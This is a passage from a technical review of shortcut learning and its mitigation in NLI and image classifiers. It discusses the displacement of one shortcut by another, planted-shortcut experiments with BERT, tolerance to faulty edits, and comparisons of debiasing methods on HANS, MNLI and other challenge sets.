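| Only A | 1.3 | 2.8 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Only B | 0.7 | −0.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Both | −2.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

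At first, the model gets the third group right because the core and A together outweigh B. Without A, the core alone doesn't outweigh B. In general, removing a shortcut makes the model stop getting a group right if the shortcut pointed to the right label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. Here the margin was 0.7 and A's salience is 1.5.

Removing A raises the lowest margin in the table from −2.3 to −0.8. The paper proves that removing more shortcuts always raises the lowest margin, so worst-group accuracy can never fall. That guarantee helps little in this example, because worst-group accuracy is zero before and after, and the model now fails on two groups instead of one.

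Removing only some of the shortcuts can be enough, because the model gets every group right once the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the shortcuts that remain. If the core had a salience of 2.0, removing either A or B alone would be enough, with a lowest margin of 0.2 after removing A and 0.5 after removing B. When several shortcuts must be removed, starting with the most salient requires the fewest removals.

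The model also implies that once A is gone, it no longer matters whether A misleads, so the last two groups have the same margin. The subsampling results on UrbanCars fit this well. With background labels, the drop was 36.4 points when only the object misled and 35.8 when both did. With object labels, it was 60.2 points when only the background misled and 62.4 when both did. Group DRO with background labels had a drop of 26.9 points when only the object misled and 56.5 when both did, which suggests that it only partly removed the background shortcut.

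### Lost opposition and increased reliance

B's weight in the logistic model is the same before and after A is removed, so the model does not replace A with B. Changing B from one value to the other moves the total by 3.6 with or without A. The only difference is that A, which sometimes outweighed B, no longer contributes to the total.

Removing A still has a large effect on predictions. Features with saliences of 1.0 and 1.5 are right about 73% and 82% of the time, and two such features disagree on about 35% of training examples. Before mitigation, B determines the prediction only in those cases. After A is removed, B always outweighs the core feature, so changing B would reverse every prediction. This is displacement because B determines more predictions, even though the model gives it no more weight.

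An increase in reliance is different because training makes the model respond more strongly to B. This can happen when two shortcuts carry overlapping information, which the linear model rules out by assumption. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, and both are right 90% of the time. Their combined salience should be about 2.2, and a model that splits it evenly gives 1.1 to each. Removing A then doubles B's salience to 2.2. Shortcuts in language data often overlap. In HANS, for example, every pair that fits the subsequence heuristic also fits the lexical overlap heuristic.

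*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) shows weight moving between correlated features in artificial data where the true weights are known. When a shortcut carried nearly the same information as two other features combined, penalizing the absolute values of the weights put all the weight on the shortcut, while penalizing their squares spread it over all three features.

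Accuracy alone can't distinguish greater reliance on the second shortcut from the loss of the first shortcut's opposing influence, since both produce the same errors. The accuracy drops on UrbanCars therefore don't establish that the networks responded more strongly to the second shortcut, although Li and colleagues describe the result as amplified reliance. A more direct test is to measure how much editing the second shortcut changes the model's raw score, both before and after mitigation.

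*Peel, Don't Whack* reports such measurements for image networks, with mixed results. One experiment used bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. After the watermark was removed, a ResNet-50's average response to a change of background rose from 4.4 to 5.0. Its response to a change of bird also rose, from 9.3 to 11.2, so the background became slightly less important relative to the bird. This looks like a general increase in the scale of the scores, which can vary between training runs, according to the paper.

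Another experiment gives stronger evidence that removing some shortcuts can lead a network to use another. The network had four shortcuts available, and in one of five runs it initially made little use of the faintest, a pattern of stripes. Randomizing the stripes moved its score by 0.08 on average. After training removed the other three shortcuts, the same edit moved the score by 2.97.

Counting changed predictions instead of measuring score changes can hide a shortcut. Suppose the core feature has a salience of 1.0 and two shortcuts have 0.8 each. When all three agree, the total is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers it to 1.0, which is still positive, so the prediction doesn't change. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the prediction flips. In a test with eight shortcuts, a search based on changed predictions found nothing to remove in three of five runs, while a search based on score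 changes found all eight every time.

### How well the rule predicts trained models

The rule is nearly exact in simulations that follow the model's assumptions. *Peel, Don't Whack* fitted logistic regressions to 100,000 examples each and compared the results with 7,680 of the rule's predictions about flip groups. 0.39% of the predictions did not match the regressions, all near the boundary. When the rule predicted that removing a shortcut would break a group, the removal did break it in 98.4% of cases. This fell to 35% when the edits reached only half of the training examples, because the edited shortcut kept some of its weight.

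The hardest test for deep networks used small pictures of cats and dogs with a colored patch, a tint, a border and faint stripes, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 99.2% in-distribution and 0% on its worst group. Removing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, about as high as this network could reach using only the animals.

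Removing one more shortcut from each possible combination gave 512 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. When the removed shortcut had been counteracting another shortcut that still misled the model, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

Under the rule, removing a helpful shortcut should do no harm in groups where all the misleading shortcuts are already gone, but accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points on average. This expectation depends on the core feature always indicating the correct answer. In these pictures, the network often misidentified the animal, and the remaining shortcuts had been offsetting those errors.

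The bird photographs gave smaller effects in the same direction. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background removed and to 98.2% with both removed. The rule predicted the direction of the effects here but not their size. When the paper put the network's average saliences into the formula, every margin was positive, so no group should have failed.

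None of these tests used text. The paper also trains BERT on MNLI and tests it on HANS, but only to compare mitigation methods, so the results don't show what happens when one shortcut misleads and another helps. Adding twelve kinds of automatic rewrites to the training data raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, and a product of experts with a hand-built bias model reached 69.8%. In a third method, the rewrites were selected in stages. Accuracy fell to 56.6% after the first selection and rose to 62.3% after later ones, which resembles the effect but doesn't test the rule. Experiments that plant a second shortcut in text, like those of Ravichander and colleagues, come closer to testing it.

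### How many faulty edits the model can tolerate

So far, each edit has changed a shortcut and left everything else alone. In practice a program often writes the edits and another program, the validator, checks them. Sometimes the validator accepts an edit that has changed the core feature while the example keeps its old label. *Peel, Don't Whack* calls this a false accept. If $p$ is the core's accuracy in training and $\delta$ the share of false accepts among the edited examples, the core appears to be right only

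$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$$

of the time. Its salience falls accordingly, and at some point the remaining shortcuts outweigh it. Every flip group stays correct as long as $\delta$ is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

where $R$ is the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a salience back into a probability.

With a core accuracy of 0.95 and no uncovered shortcut, $R = 0$ and $\sigma(R) = 0.5$, so the tolerance is $0.45/0.9 = 0.5$. One uncovered shortcut with an accuracy of 0.8 gives $\sigma(R) = 0.8$ and a tolerance of $0.15/0.9$, or about 0.17. A second shortcut with the same accuracy cuts the tolerance to about 0.01. Leaving shortcuts in place therefore requires much cleaner edits for the rest.

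If the training data contain no noise and the remaining shortcuts are always right, accepting a single faulty edit can make the model ignore the core feature. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance to faulty edits. According to the paper's proof, one genuine example in which a remaining shortcut points to the wrong answer would also restore some tolerance.

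Deep networks followed the formula only loosely. On the cat and dog pictures, accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing at a threshold. On the bird photographs, with only the background removed, 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the formula's limit was 10%. The formula assumes that the labels are equally common, but only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Correcting for this lowered the limit to 3%, but the correction was derived after the failure was observed.

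The paper also offers a certificate, an upper limit on a trained model's error when the tested edits are applied. It adds two quantities and an allowance for sampling error:

$$\text{error after edits} \;\le\; \text{ordinary error} + \max_t \frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\bar\delta_t} + \text{sampling allowance}$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the share of accepted edits of type $t$ that change the model's prediction, and $\bar\delta_t$ is an upper estimate of the false-accept rate, based on a checked sample of edits. For the bird classifier, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, and the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

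The certificate holds only if the validator doesn't favor some valid edits over others. When a simulated validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed a prediction, the certified error limit failed in 98% of trials. The certificate also doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody thought to edit, and it covers only one type of edit at a time. In another simulation, adding up the terms for two shortcuts would suggest an error of at most 52%, but reversing both together gave an error of 100%.

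### Which shortcuts models learn first

In the logistic model, salience depends only on how often a shortcut is right. Language models also learn some shortcuts more easily than others that are equally reliable. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared several shortcuts in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on questions that every shortcut under study could solve, then tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve.

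Three shortcuts were available for finding the answer in a passage: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, or picking the only name or number of the right type. Both models relied most on the first sentence. But they also did better on questions that one of the other two shortcuts could solve than on questions where all three failed, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts. A method that removed only the first-sentence shortcut would start from a model that already used the others.

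Early in training on multiple-choice questions, the models preferred the option with the most word overlap. Later, they came to prefer an option containing a word that often marks correct answers. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these models can detect overlap from the start but need hundreds of training steps to learn a word's link to the label. A bias model taken early in training could therefore represent a different shortcut from the one that matters at the end, as happened on UrbanCars.

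They also used description length to measure how easy each shortcut is to learn. Description length is roughly the number of bits needed to send someone the correct answers, using a model that learns from the answers already sent. On one dataset of real search questions, BERT needed 6.3 kilobits when the first-sentence shortcut worked and about 12 kilobits when either of the other two worked. On another dataset, sentence similarity was the easiest shortcut for RoBERTa to learn, so the ranking was not universal.

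The easier shortcuts were also easier to counteract. BERT did equally well with and without the first-sentence shortcut when 70% of its training examples contradicted it. The marker-word shortcut required 80%, and the overlap shortcut 90%. For sentence similarity and answer type, almost no proportion of counterexamples made performance equal. Adding counterexamples may therefore remove the most obvious shortcut and leave the harder ones in place.

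### Why training data cannot identify the core feature

All these methods depend on someone deciding which feature is the core. *Peel, Don't Whack* gives a short proof that the training data can't determine this. Suppose two features, X and Y, both predict the label. X could be the core and Y a shortcut, or the reverse, and both cases can produce exactly the same training data.

On some test inputs, X and Y disagree because the shortcut misleads. X indicates the correct label in the first world, and Y indicates it in the second. Each input therefore has opposite labels in the two worlds, so an answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. A classifier's accuracies on these inputs in the two worlds must add up to 100%, so if it scores 90% in one, it scores 10% in the other. No amount of training data of the same kind would be enough to determine which world the classifier is in.

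Information about which features are shortcuts has to come from another source, such as group labels or the judgment that changing the background should not change the answer. Methods that use weak bias models instead assume that whatever a limited model learns easily is a shortcut, which fails if the core feature is easier to learn.

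## Experiments with a second, hidden shortcut

Training data alone can't show which feature is the core one, so displacement is easiest to study in data that researchers build. Ravichander and colleagues built six small datasets, each with one shortcut that the mitigation targeted and another that it didn't. The untargeted shortcut represents those that nobody has noticed in a real dataset.

### Six tasks with two planted shortcuts

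Each example is a pair of sentences or number sequences with one of two labels. In Lexical Inference, for instance, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence ending in "illness". The targeted shortcut is a single token. Replacing "hate" with "like" marks an example as entailment, and replacing it with "love" marks it as non-entailment. The untargeted shortcut is an overlap between the two sentences. Adding the same phrase to the start of both marks entailment, and adding different phrases marks non-entailment.

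| Task | What the label depends on | Token shortcut | Overlap shortcut | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Number | Which of two sequences starts with the larger number | An added "1" or "2" | The last numbers match, or the next-to-last ones do | 5,000 |
| Sum Numbers | Which sequence's first five numbers have the larger sum | Same | Same | 5,000 |
| Factorization | Whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | Same | Same | 5,000 |
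| Lexical Inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | "like" or "love" | Same or different opening phrase | 2,808 |
| Logical Inference | Whether a statement with "and" and "or" is true of a list of people | "running" or "cycling" | Same or different closing phrase | 20,000 |
| Commonsense Inference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "Inside" or "Within" | Same or different opening phrase | 2,080 |

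Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance with a bias probability. This is the share of test examples containing a shortcut on which the model predicts the label that the shortcut indicates:

$$b = P(\hat y = y_{\text{shortcut}})$$

In the test data, the shortcut indicates the true label half the time. A value of 0.5 therefore means the shortcut has no influence, and 1.0 means the model always follows it. A separate test set with neither shortcut measures whether the model can do the task.

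They trained BERT in the ordinary way and with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They supplied the bias model's predictions directly, setting them to 0.5 wherever the token was absent. Because they didn't train a bias model, a poorly trained one can't explain the results.

### What happened to the untargeted shortcut

| Task and method | Token (targeted) | Overlap (untargeted) | Accuracy without shortcuts |
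|---|---|---|---|
| **Commonsense Inference** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 0.924 | 0.727 | 0.502 |
| Reweighting | 0.474 | 1.000 | 0.511 |
| Product of experts | 0.477 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.683 | 0.652 | 0.498 |
| **Logical Inference** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 0.847 | 0.637 | 1.000 |
| Reweighting | 0.492 | 0.904 | 0.997 |
| Product of experts | 0.495 | 0.746 | 0.938 |
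| Confidence regularization | 0.553 | 0.627 | 0.991 |
| **Greater Number** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 0.986 | 0.534 | 0.945 |
| Reweighting | 0.501 | 0.590 | 0.940 |
| Product of experts | 0.502 | 0.603 | 0.940 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.525 | 0.587 | 0.855 |

On Commonsense Inference, reweighting stopped BERT from using the token, but the model then followed the overlap shortcut on every test example that contained that shortcut. Its accuracy without shortcuts stayed near 50%, so it never learned to resolve pronouns. A challenge set for the token would have made this look like a success, because these figures imply that accuracy on examples where the token misleads rose from about 8% to about 53%.

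BERT could do Logical Inference perfectly when neither shortcut was present, but it still used the shortcuts when they were. Assuming it was right whenever a shortcut was right, a bias probability of $b$ means it got a fraction $2b-1$ of the misleading examples wrong. Reweighting would then have cut the error rate on examples with misleading tokens from about 69% to zero, but raised it on examples with misleading overlaps from about 27% to 81%. Being able to do the task therefore did not prevent displacement. There was much less displacement on Greater Number.

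Reweighting and product of experts increased the overlap shortcut's bias probability on all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it on three and reduced it on the other three, although the paper describes the increase as consistent. On Commonsense Inference, confidence regularization left much of the token's influence in place, with a bias probability of 0.683, so the model could still use the token instead of overlap. On Factorization, it reduced the token's bias probability to 0.547, while the overlap shortcut's rose from 0.687 to 0.760.

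### Greater reliance or lost opposition?

These results meet the definition of displacement but, as on UrbanCars, they could come from greater reliance on the second shortcut or only from the first shortcut no longer counteracting it. The bias probability can't distinguish between these explanations because it averages over examples where the token agrees with the overlap shortcut, disagrees with it or is missing.

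A rough calculation shows that lost opposition could be enough. Suppose that each of these three cases makes up a third of the test examples, and that the untreated model ignores the overlap shortcut whenever the token is present. In those two thirds, its predictions match the overlap shortcut half the time. If it follows the overlap shortcut at a rate of $c$ when the token is missing, the overall figure is

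$$b_{\text{before}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,c = \frac{1+c}{3}$$

If mitigation only removes the token's influence, the treated model follows the overlap shortcut at the same rate $c$ everywhere, so $c$ is the bias probability after mitigation. On Factorization, $c$ was 0.995 under reweighting, which implies a bias probability of 0.665 before mitigation. The measured value was 0.687. The implied and measured values were even closer on Logical Inference (0.635 and 0.637) and Greater Number (0.530 and 0.534). On Lexical Inference, the untreated model used the overlap shortcut more than the calculation implies, so the rise after mitigation was smaller than removing the token's influence would predict.

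However, this comparison assumes that the token is missing from one third of the examples. If it were missing from half, the implied value for Factorization would be about 0.75, and the measured 0.687 would suggest that reliance on the overlap shortcut did increase.

A direct test would compare the two models only on examples without the token. If the untreated model already follows the overlap shortcut on nearly all of them, mitigation has only removed a competing shortcut. Raw scores would be a better measure here too, since a bias probability can't rise above 1.0. Researchers could change "once more" to "once again" in one of two matching sentences and compare how much each model's score changes. They should also edit the core feature, because *Peel, Don't Whack* proves for its linear model that removing a shortcut can rescale all the remaining weights by a common factor. Mitigation would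 have increased reliance on overlap only if the effect of the wording change grew relative to the effect of editing the core feature.

### When mitigation helps the model do the task

Ravichander and colleagues also trained BERT on versions of the datasets in which the token was the only shortcut. With no other shortcut available, a treated model has to learn the task or guess. The table gives its accuracy on test data without the token.

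| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Number | 86.73% | 95.51% | 95.19% | 79.60% |
| Sum Numbers | 85.30% | 83.15% | 69.84% | 79.03% |
| Factorization | 50.10% | 49.98% | 50.15% | 49.94% |
| Lexical Inference | 72.10% | 68.40% | 70.67% | 65.80% |
| Logical Inference | 99.89% | 90.02% | 97.58% | 99.61% |
| Commonsense Inference | 50.33% | 51.60% | 52.77% | 49.99% |

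Reweighting brought the token's bias probability to about 0.5 on every task, but accuracy clearly improved only on Greater Number. That gain may partly reflect a low starting point, since ordinary training reached 94.5% on the version with both shortcuts. Accuracy on Factorization and Commonsense Inference stayed at chance under every method. The paper concludes that mitigation can be effective if the model is capable of the task, but can't be expected to help otherwise.

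Every method lowered BERT's accuracy on Logical Inference, a task it could clearly do. This seems to contradict the conclusion above, but accuracy was measured on data without the token, which can't show the main benefit of ignoring it. The untreated model had a token bias probability of 0.985, so it would have got only about 3% of the misleading examples right. After treatment, its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy without the token, which is at least 90%. On Commonsense Inference, the same kind of treatment would raise accuracy on misleading examples from zero to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Mitigation stopped BERT from using the token in both cases, but made it reliable only on the task it could learn.

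To measure difficulty independently, they calculated each task's description length, the measure that Shinoda and colleagues used for shortcuts. With two equally common labels, a model that has learned nothing needs one bit per label. Greater Number took 3,877 bits and Sum Numbers about 7,180, for test sets of roughly 16,400 examples each. Factorization took 16,426, so BERT had learned nothing useful about it. The measure was uninformative for the three sentence tasks, which took between 461 and 480 bits for 476 examples. It barely separated Logical Inference from Commonsense Inference, although BERT's accuracy was 99.89% on the first and 50.33% on the second.

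Whether a task is learnable depends on the model and the amount of training data. BERT had only 2,080 examples to learn Commonsense Inference from, so its failure there is weak evidence about larger models. A model that could already resolve pronouns would probably behave more like BERT did on Logical Inference, where it did the task well without shortcuts but was still open to displacement.

### Shortcut frequency, dataset size and label noise

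Ravichander and colleagues varied these three conditions on Lexical Inference, with each shortcut matching the label 90% of the time. They also tested filtering, which deletes every training example that contains the targeted shortcut. As that shortcut became more common, filtering lost the most accuracy because it left the fewest training examples. With larger datasets, models trained with reweighting or product of experts got better at ignoring the shortcut. Filtering did not need more data for this because the model never saw the shortcut during training.

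As the share of wrong labels grew, the untreated model and the one trained with confidence regularization relied more on the token shortcut. Models trained with the other methods relied more on the overlap shortcut, and filtering increased this reliance the most. This is probably because wrong labels make the core feature less reliable, so whichever shortcut is still available outweighs it more easily, as the additive rule for linear models would predict. Wrong labels are common in real datasets, so this is a practical concern for anyone who deletes examples to remove a single shortcut.

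They repeated the three sentence tasks with DeBERTa-large to see whether a newer model would behave differently, and found largely similar results. The only evidence for this is one figure, whose caption refers to the overlap shortcut but whose axes refer to the token. It also gives no accuracy on data without shortcuts, so it doesn't show whether DeBERTa learned the tasks that BERT could not.

### Are planted shortcuts too artificial?

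Real shortcuts are usually weaker than these. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used GPT-4o to propose surface patterns in MNLI as short pieces of code, and kept ten that were statistically linked to a label. Hypotheses with a negation were contradictions 53% of the time, and pairs that shared more than half their words were entailments 54% of the time. Both figures are well above chance for three labels but far below the 90% in the planted data. A model that loses one shortcut is unlikely to base every prediction on another this weak.

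Real shortcuts are also more numerous, which makes displacement more plausible. Ravuru and Srivastava tested which patterns a model used by having GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. They then measured how much the probability of the label associated with the pattern fell. Nine of the ten patterns had a significant effect on BERT, with average falls of 7 to 15 percentage points, and six had a significant effect on RoBERTa. The rewrites often removed several patterns together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

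BERT therefore uses several shortcuts at once on a real dataset, which is necessary for displacement to occur. The planted datasets show that targeting one shortcut can leave the model relying on another. They can't show how often this happens in MNLI, where the shortcuts are weaker and overlap with one another. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their tight control made the results somewhat less general, and that real datasets may contain more than two shortcuts.

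### Mitigating several shortcuts at once

If treating one shortcut leaves the others in place, one response is to treat several together. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to do this without listing the shortcuts. They first trained a source model with an added penalty on confident mistakes. They then trained a second model of the same design on both the true labels and the source model's predictions. While training the second model, they randomly masked 10% to 20% of the positions it attended to, so that it couldn't depend on a few fixed words. Another loss term kept its attention to the remaining positions close to the source model's.

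With BERT trained on MNLI, this raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 70.7% and changed MNLI accuracy by at most a point. The results were more mixed on PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Accuracy on pairs with different meanings rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. Part of the gain therefore came from predicting "paraphrase" less often. Reweighting with hand-made overlap features gave a better balance, with 50.6% on pairs with different meanings and 89.2% on paraphrases.

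HANS and PAWS both test word overlap, so these results can't show whether the model came to rely more on negation or sentence length. Zhao and colleagues tested clearly different shortcuts only on images, training a classifier on photographs with a different watermark for each class. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. Performance on one shortcut did not worsen as performance on the other improved, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when shortcuts are combined.

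Ravuru and Srivastava list the shortcuts and use the patterns that passed their rewriting test as targets for existing mitigation methods. In BERT, a product of experts aimed at all of them raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% and reduced the average effect of removing a targeted pattern by 52%. But lower reliance on the listed shortcuts did not guarantee a more robust model. Retraining only the last layer reduced that effect more, by 62%, yet worst-group accuracy on MNLI, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%.

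They also applied the procedure to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. The patterns included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%, but the average over all 16 groups stayed at about 77.6%. Compared with the average of three versions built from simpler lists of patterns, the model was more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identity groups and less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. One of the targeted patterns was words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably real evidence of toxicity, so the model may have missed some toxic comments because the procedure treated part of the core feature as a shortcut.

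Neither study measured a model's response to an untargeted text shortcut before and after joint mitigation, so it is still unknown whether joint mitigation avoids displacement in text. An image experiment in *Peel, Don't Whack* suggests that it avoids displacement only among the shortcuts it covers. The pictures contained eight planted shortcuts, and training removed four of them together. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 percentage points on groups of pictures where only the other four could mislead. Eleven of these fifteen groups got significantly worse, and none improved.

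## Whether gains on one NLI challenge set carry over to others

Experiments with planted shortcuts show that displacement can happen. Researchers can check for it on real data by applying a mitigation method for one shortcut to a model trained on MNLI, then testing the model on a challenge set for another shortcut. Few have done this, and most papers that introduced a mitigation method report little beyond accuracy on MNLI and HANS. The broader comparisons found clear gains on HANS when a method targeted word overlap, and mostly small gains and losses on tests the methods did not target.

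### What the original papers tested

The table below shows each method's change, in percentage points, from the untreated BERT-base in the same paper. "Hard" is the part of MNLI that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The last two methods use a weak bias model and don't specify a shortcut, but their HANS scores are in the targeted column because weak models learn word overlap. For one of them, the TinyBERT method from Sanh and colleagues, the figures come from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, in which Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) re-ran it for comparison.

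| Method | Targeted shortcut | MNLI | Targeted test | Untargeted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, reweighting | Overlap | −0.7 | HANS +6.8 | None |
| Clark and colleagues, product of experts | Overlap | −1.3 | HANS +5.5 | None |
| Clark and colleagues, learned-mixin | Overlap | +0.1 | HANS +1.6 | None |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product of experts | Overlap | 0.0 | HANS +4.4 | Hard +0.4 |
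| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss | Overlap | −0.2 | HANS +7.4 | Hard +0.1 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product of experts | Hypothesis clues | +0.3 | Hard +1.7 | HANS −1.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss | Hypothesis clues | +0.3 | Hard +1.4 | HANS −1.2 |
| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization | Overlap | 0.0 | HANS +8.0 | Four other datasets, −0.6 to +1.4 (from their later paper) |
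| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization | Hypothesis clues | +0.3 | Hard +1.5 | None |
| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization with a weak bias model | None named | −0.6 | HANS +6.2 | Four other datasets, +0.4 to +3.0 |
| TinyBERT bias model, re-run by Korakakis and colleagues | None named | −1.1 | HANS +9.4 | Stress tests −0.6 |

The gains on HANS are well established. Several research groups found them with different objectives. Most of the gains were between 4 and 9 points, with MNLI scores falling by about a point or less.

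The last column has much less evidence. Clark and colleagues also tested their methods on question answering and on questions about images, but they trained a new model with a new bias model for each task. Those results show that the methods work on several tasks, but not that one treated model resists several shortcuts. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues trained separate models against overlap and hypothesis clues and tested each only on its own challenge set.

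Of these papers, only the one by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tests a model treated for one named shortcut on the challenge set for another. Treating overlap barely changed accuracy on Hard, and treating hypothesis clues slightly lowered accuracy on HANS, so robustness to one shortcut brought almost no robustness to the other. The losses on HANS are too small to count as displacement, because the untreated model's score varied with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over four runs, which makes its average alone uncertain by about a point.

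They also treated both shortcuts together. Joint product of experts raised scores by 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on Hard, and joint debiased focal loss raised them by 7.2 and 0.8. These gains are close to those from the separate treatments, so treating two known shortcuts jointly seems to lose little of the benefit.

Results on other NLI datasets look somewhat better. With BERT trained on SNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues improved accuracy on ten of twelve other datasets, by 0.7 to 1.7 points with debiased focal loss and by 0.2 to 3.8 points with product of experts. The two exceptions were the two versions of MNLI, which share many of SNLI's shortcuts. However, they tuned the debiasing strength separately for each dataset, using labeled examples from it, and the model without debiasing had no such setting to tune.

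Utama and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, without tuning on the new datasets. A model treated for overlap gained 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail, but lost 0.5 on RTE and 0.6 on the GLUE diagnostic set. A model treated with a weak bias model gained on all four, by 1.1 points on average, possibly because the weak model covers more than one shortcut. Of the ten weak models they trained, one failed to learn anything. The other nine did much better on examples that overlap solves (79–85%) than on the rest (56–59%), with a similar gap for hypothesis clues (72–77% against 48–50%). The results are consistent with broader treatments transferring better, but the support is weak because the differences are about a point and were reported without standard deviations.

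### What a gain on HANS consists of

Averaging the published scores for the three heuristics shows how each model did on the two halves of HANS.

| Model | Overlap gives the right answer | Overlap misleads | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, untreated | 98.4% | 26.4% | 62.4% |
| Reweighting | 77.7% | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| Product of experts | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 98.1% | 29.9% | 64.0% |
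| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, untreated | 98.4% | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | 96.0% | 36.6% | 66.3% |
| Debiased focal loss | 90.0% | 48.5% | 69.3% |

Reweighting and debiased focal loss produced very different models with almost the same overall score. The reweighted model got more than a fifth of the true entailments wrong, and the product of experts from Clark and colleagues got more than a third wrong.

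Reweighting produced no overall gain on the lexical overlap pairs, which make up a third of HANS. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 49.0% to 77.4%, but accuracy on the others fell from 96.3% to 67.9%, so the average stayed at 72.7%. Product of experts lowered that average to 67.5%. The gains on the whole set came from the subsequence and constituent pairs, where the untreated model answered "entailment" almost every time. Confidence regularization showed a similar pattern, gaining 0.9 points on lexical overlap, 13.8 on subsequence and 9.3 on constituent pairs. Debiased focal loss did better on lexical overlap, raising the average from 72.6% to 77.9%.

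Even a real rise in average accuracy could come partly from a model answering "entailment" less readily. A model that gives this answer to nearly everything may still score true entailments somewhat higher than non-entailments. Raising the score required for an "entailment" answer would then improve accuracy without the model learning anything new about grammar.

Some of the gain is also unrelated to the shortcut. As a control in *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues trained BERT to match the probabilities of an ordinary BERT teacher, without using a bias model. HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, compared with 69.1% for the full method. About 3 points of the full method's 8-point gain therefore didn't require information about word overlap.

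### One set of models on many tests

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the broadest comparison in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT-base models on MNLI to rely less on one of three shortcuts (word overlap, clues in the hypothesis or sentence length) and ran every model on the same tests. Each column for one of these shortcuts gives two accuracies, the first with reweighting and the second with product of experts.

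| Test | Untreated | Treated for overlap | Treated for hypothesis clues | Treated for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 65.7 / 63.8 | 56.9 / 59.5 |
| SNLI Hard | 72.2 | 70.9 / 71.4 | 72.6 / 71.8 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
| MNLI pairs with misleading words in the hypothesis | 73.9 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| Pairs with misleading words across both sentences | 65.4 | 64.8 / 64.2 | 67.1 / 68.9 | 64.9 / 66.9 |
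| Synonyms, antonyms and similar word relations | 85.6 | 87.0 / 87.8 | 86.0 / 85.0 | 85.7 / 85.5 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.8 / 81.7 | 82.0 / 82.3 | 81.3 / 83.7 |
| Mismatched sentence lengths | 82.2 | 82.3 / 81.7 | 81.6 / 81.1 | 82.6 / 82.7 |
| Average of four other datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 / 56.6 | 57.5 / 56.7 | 57.9 / 57.5 |
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 83.5 | 84.2 / 82.8 | 84.3 / 83.3 | 80.3 / 80.9 |

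Gains in one category came with losses in others. Treating overlap raised accuracy on HANS by 5.4 and 7.2 points, but accuracy fell in nine of the twelve results on the other challenge sets. The largest loss, 3.8 points on misleading words in the hypothesis, is consistent with a shift in reliance from overlap to clues in the hypothesis. But that test has only about 370 pairs, so the loss amounts to 14 of them. All six treated models also averaged 0.1 to 1.4 points lower than the untreated one on the four other datasets.

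Liu and colleagues conclude that each treatment improved accuracy on its own challenge set. The improvement is clear for overlap, but the gains for length were at most half a point, and product of experts aimed at hypothesis clues slightly lowered accuracy on both hypothesis tests.

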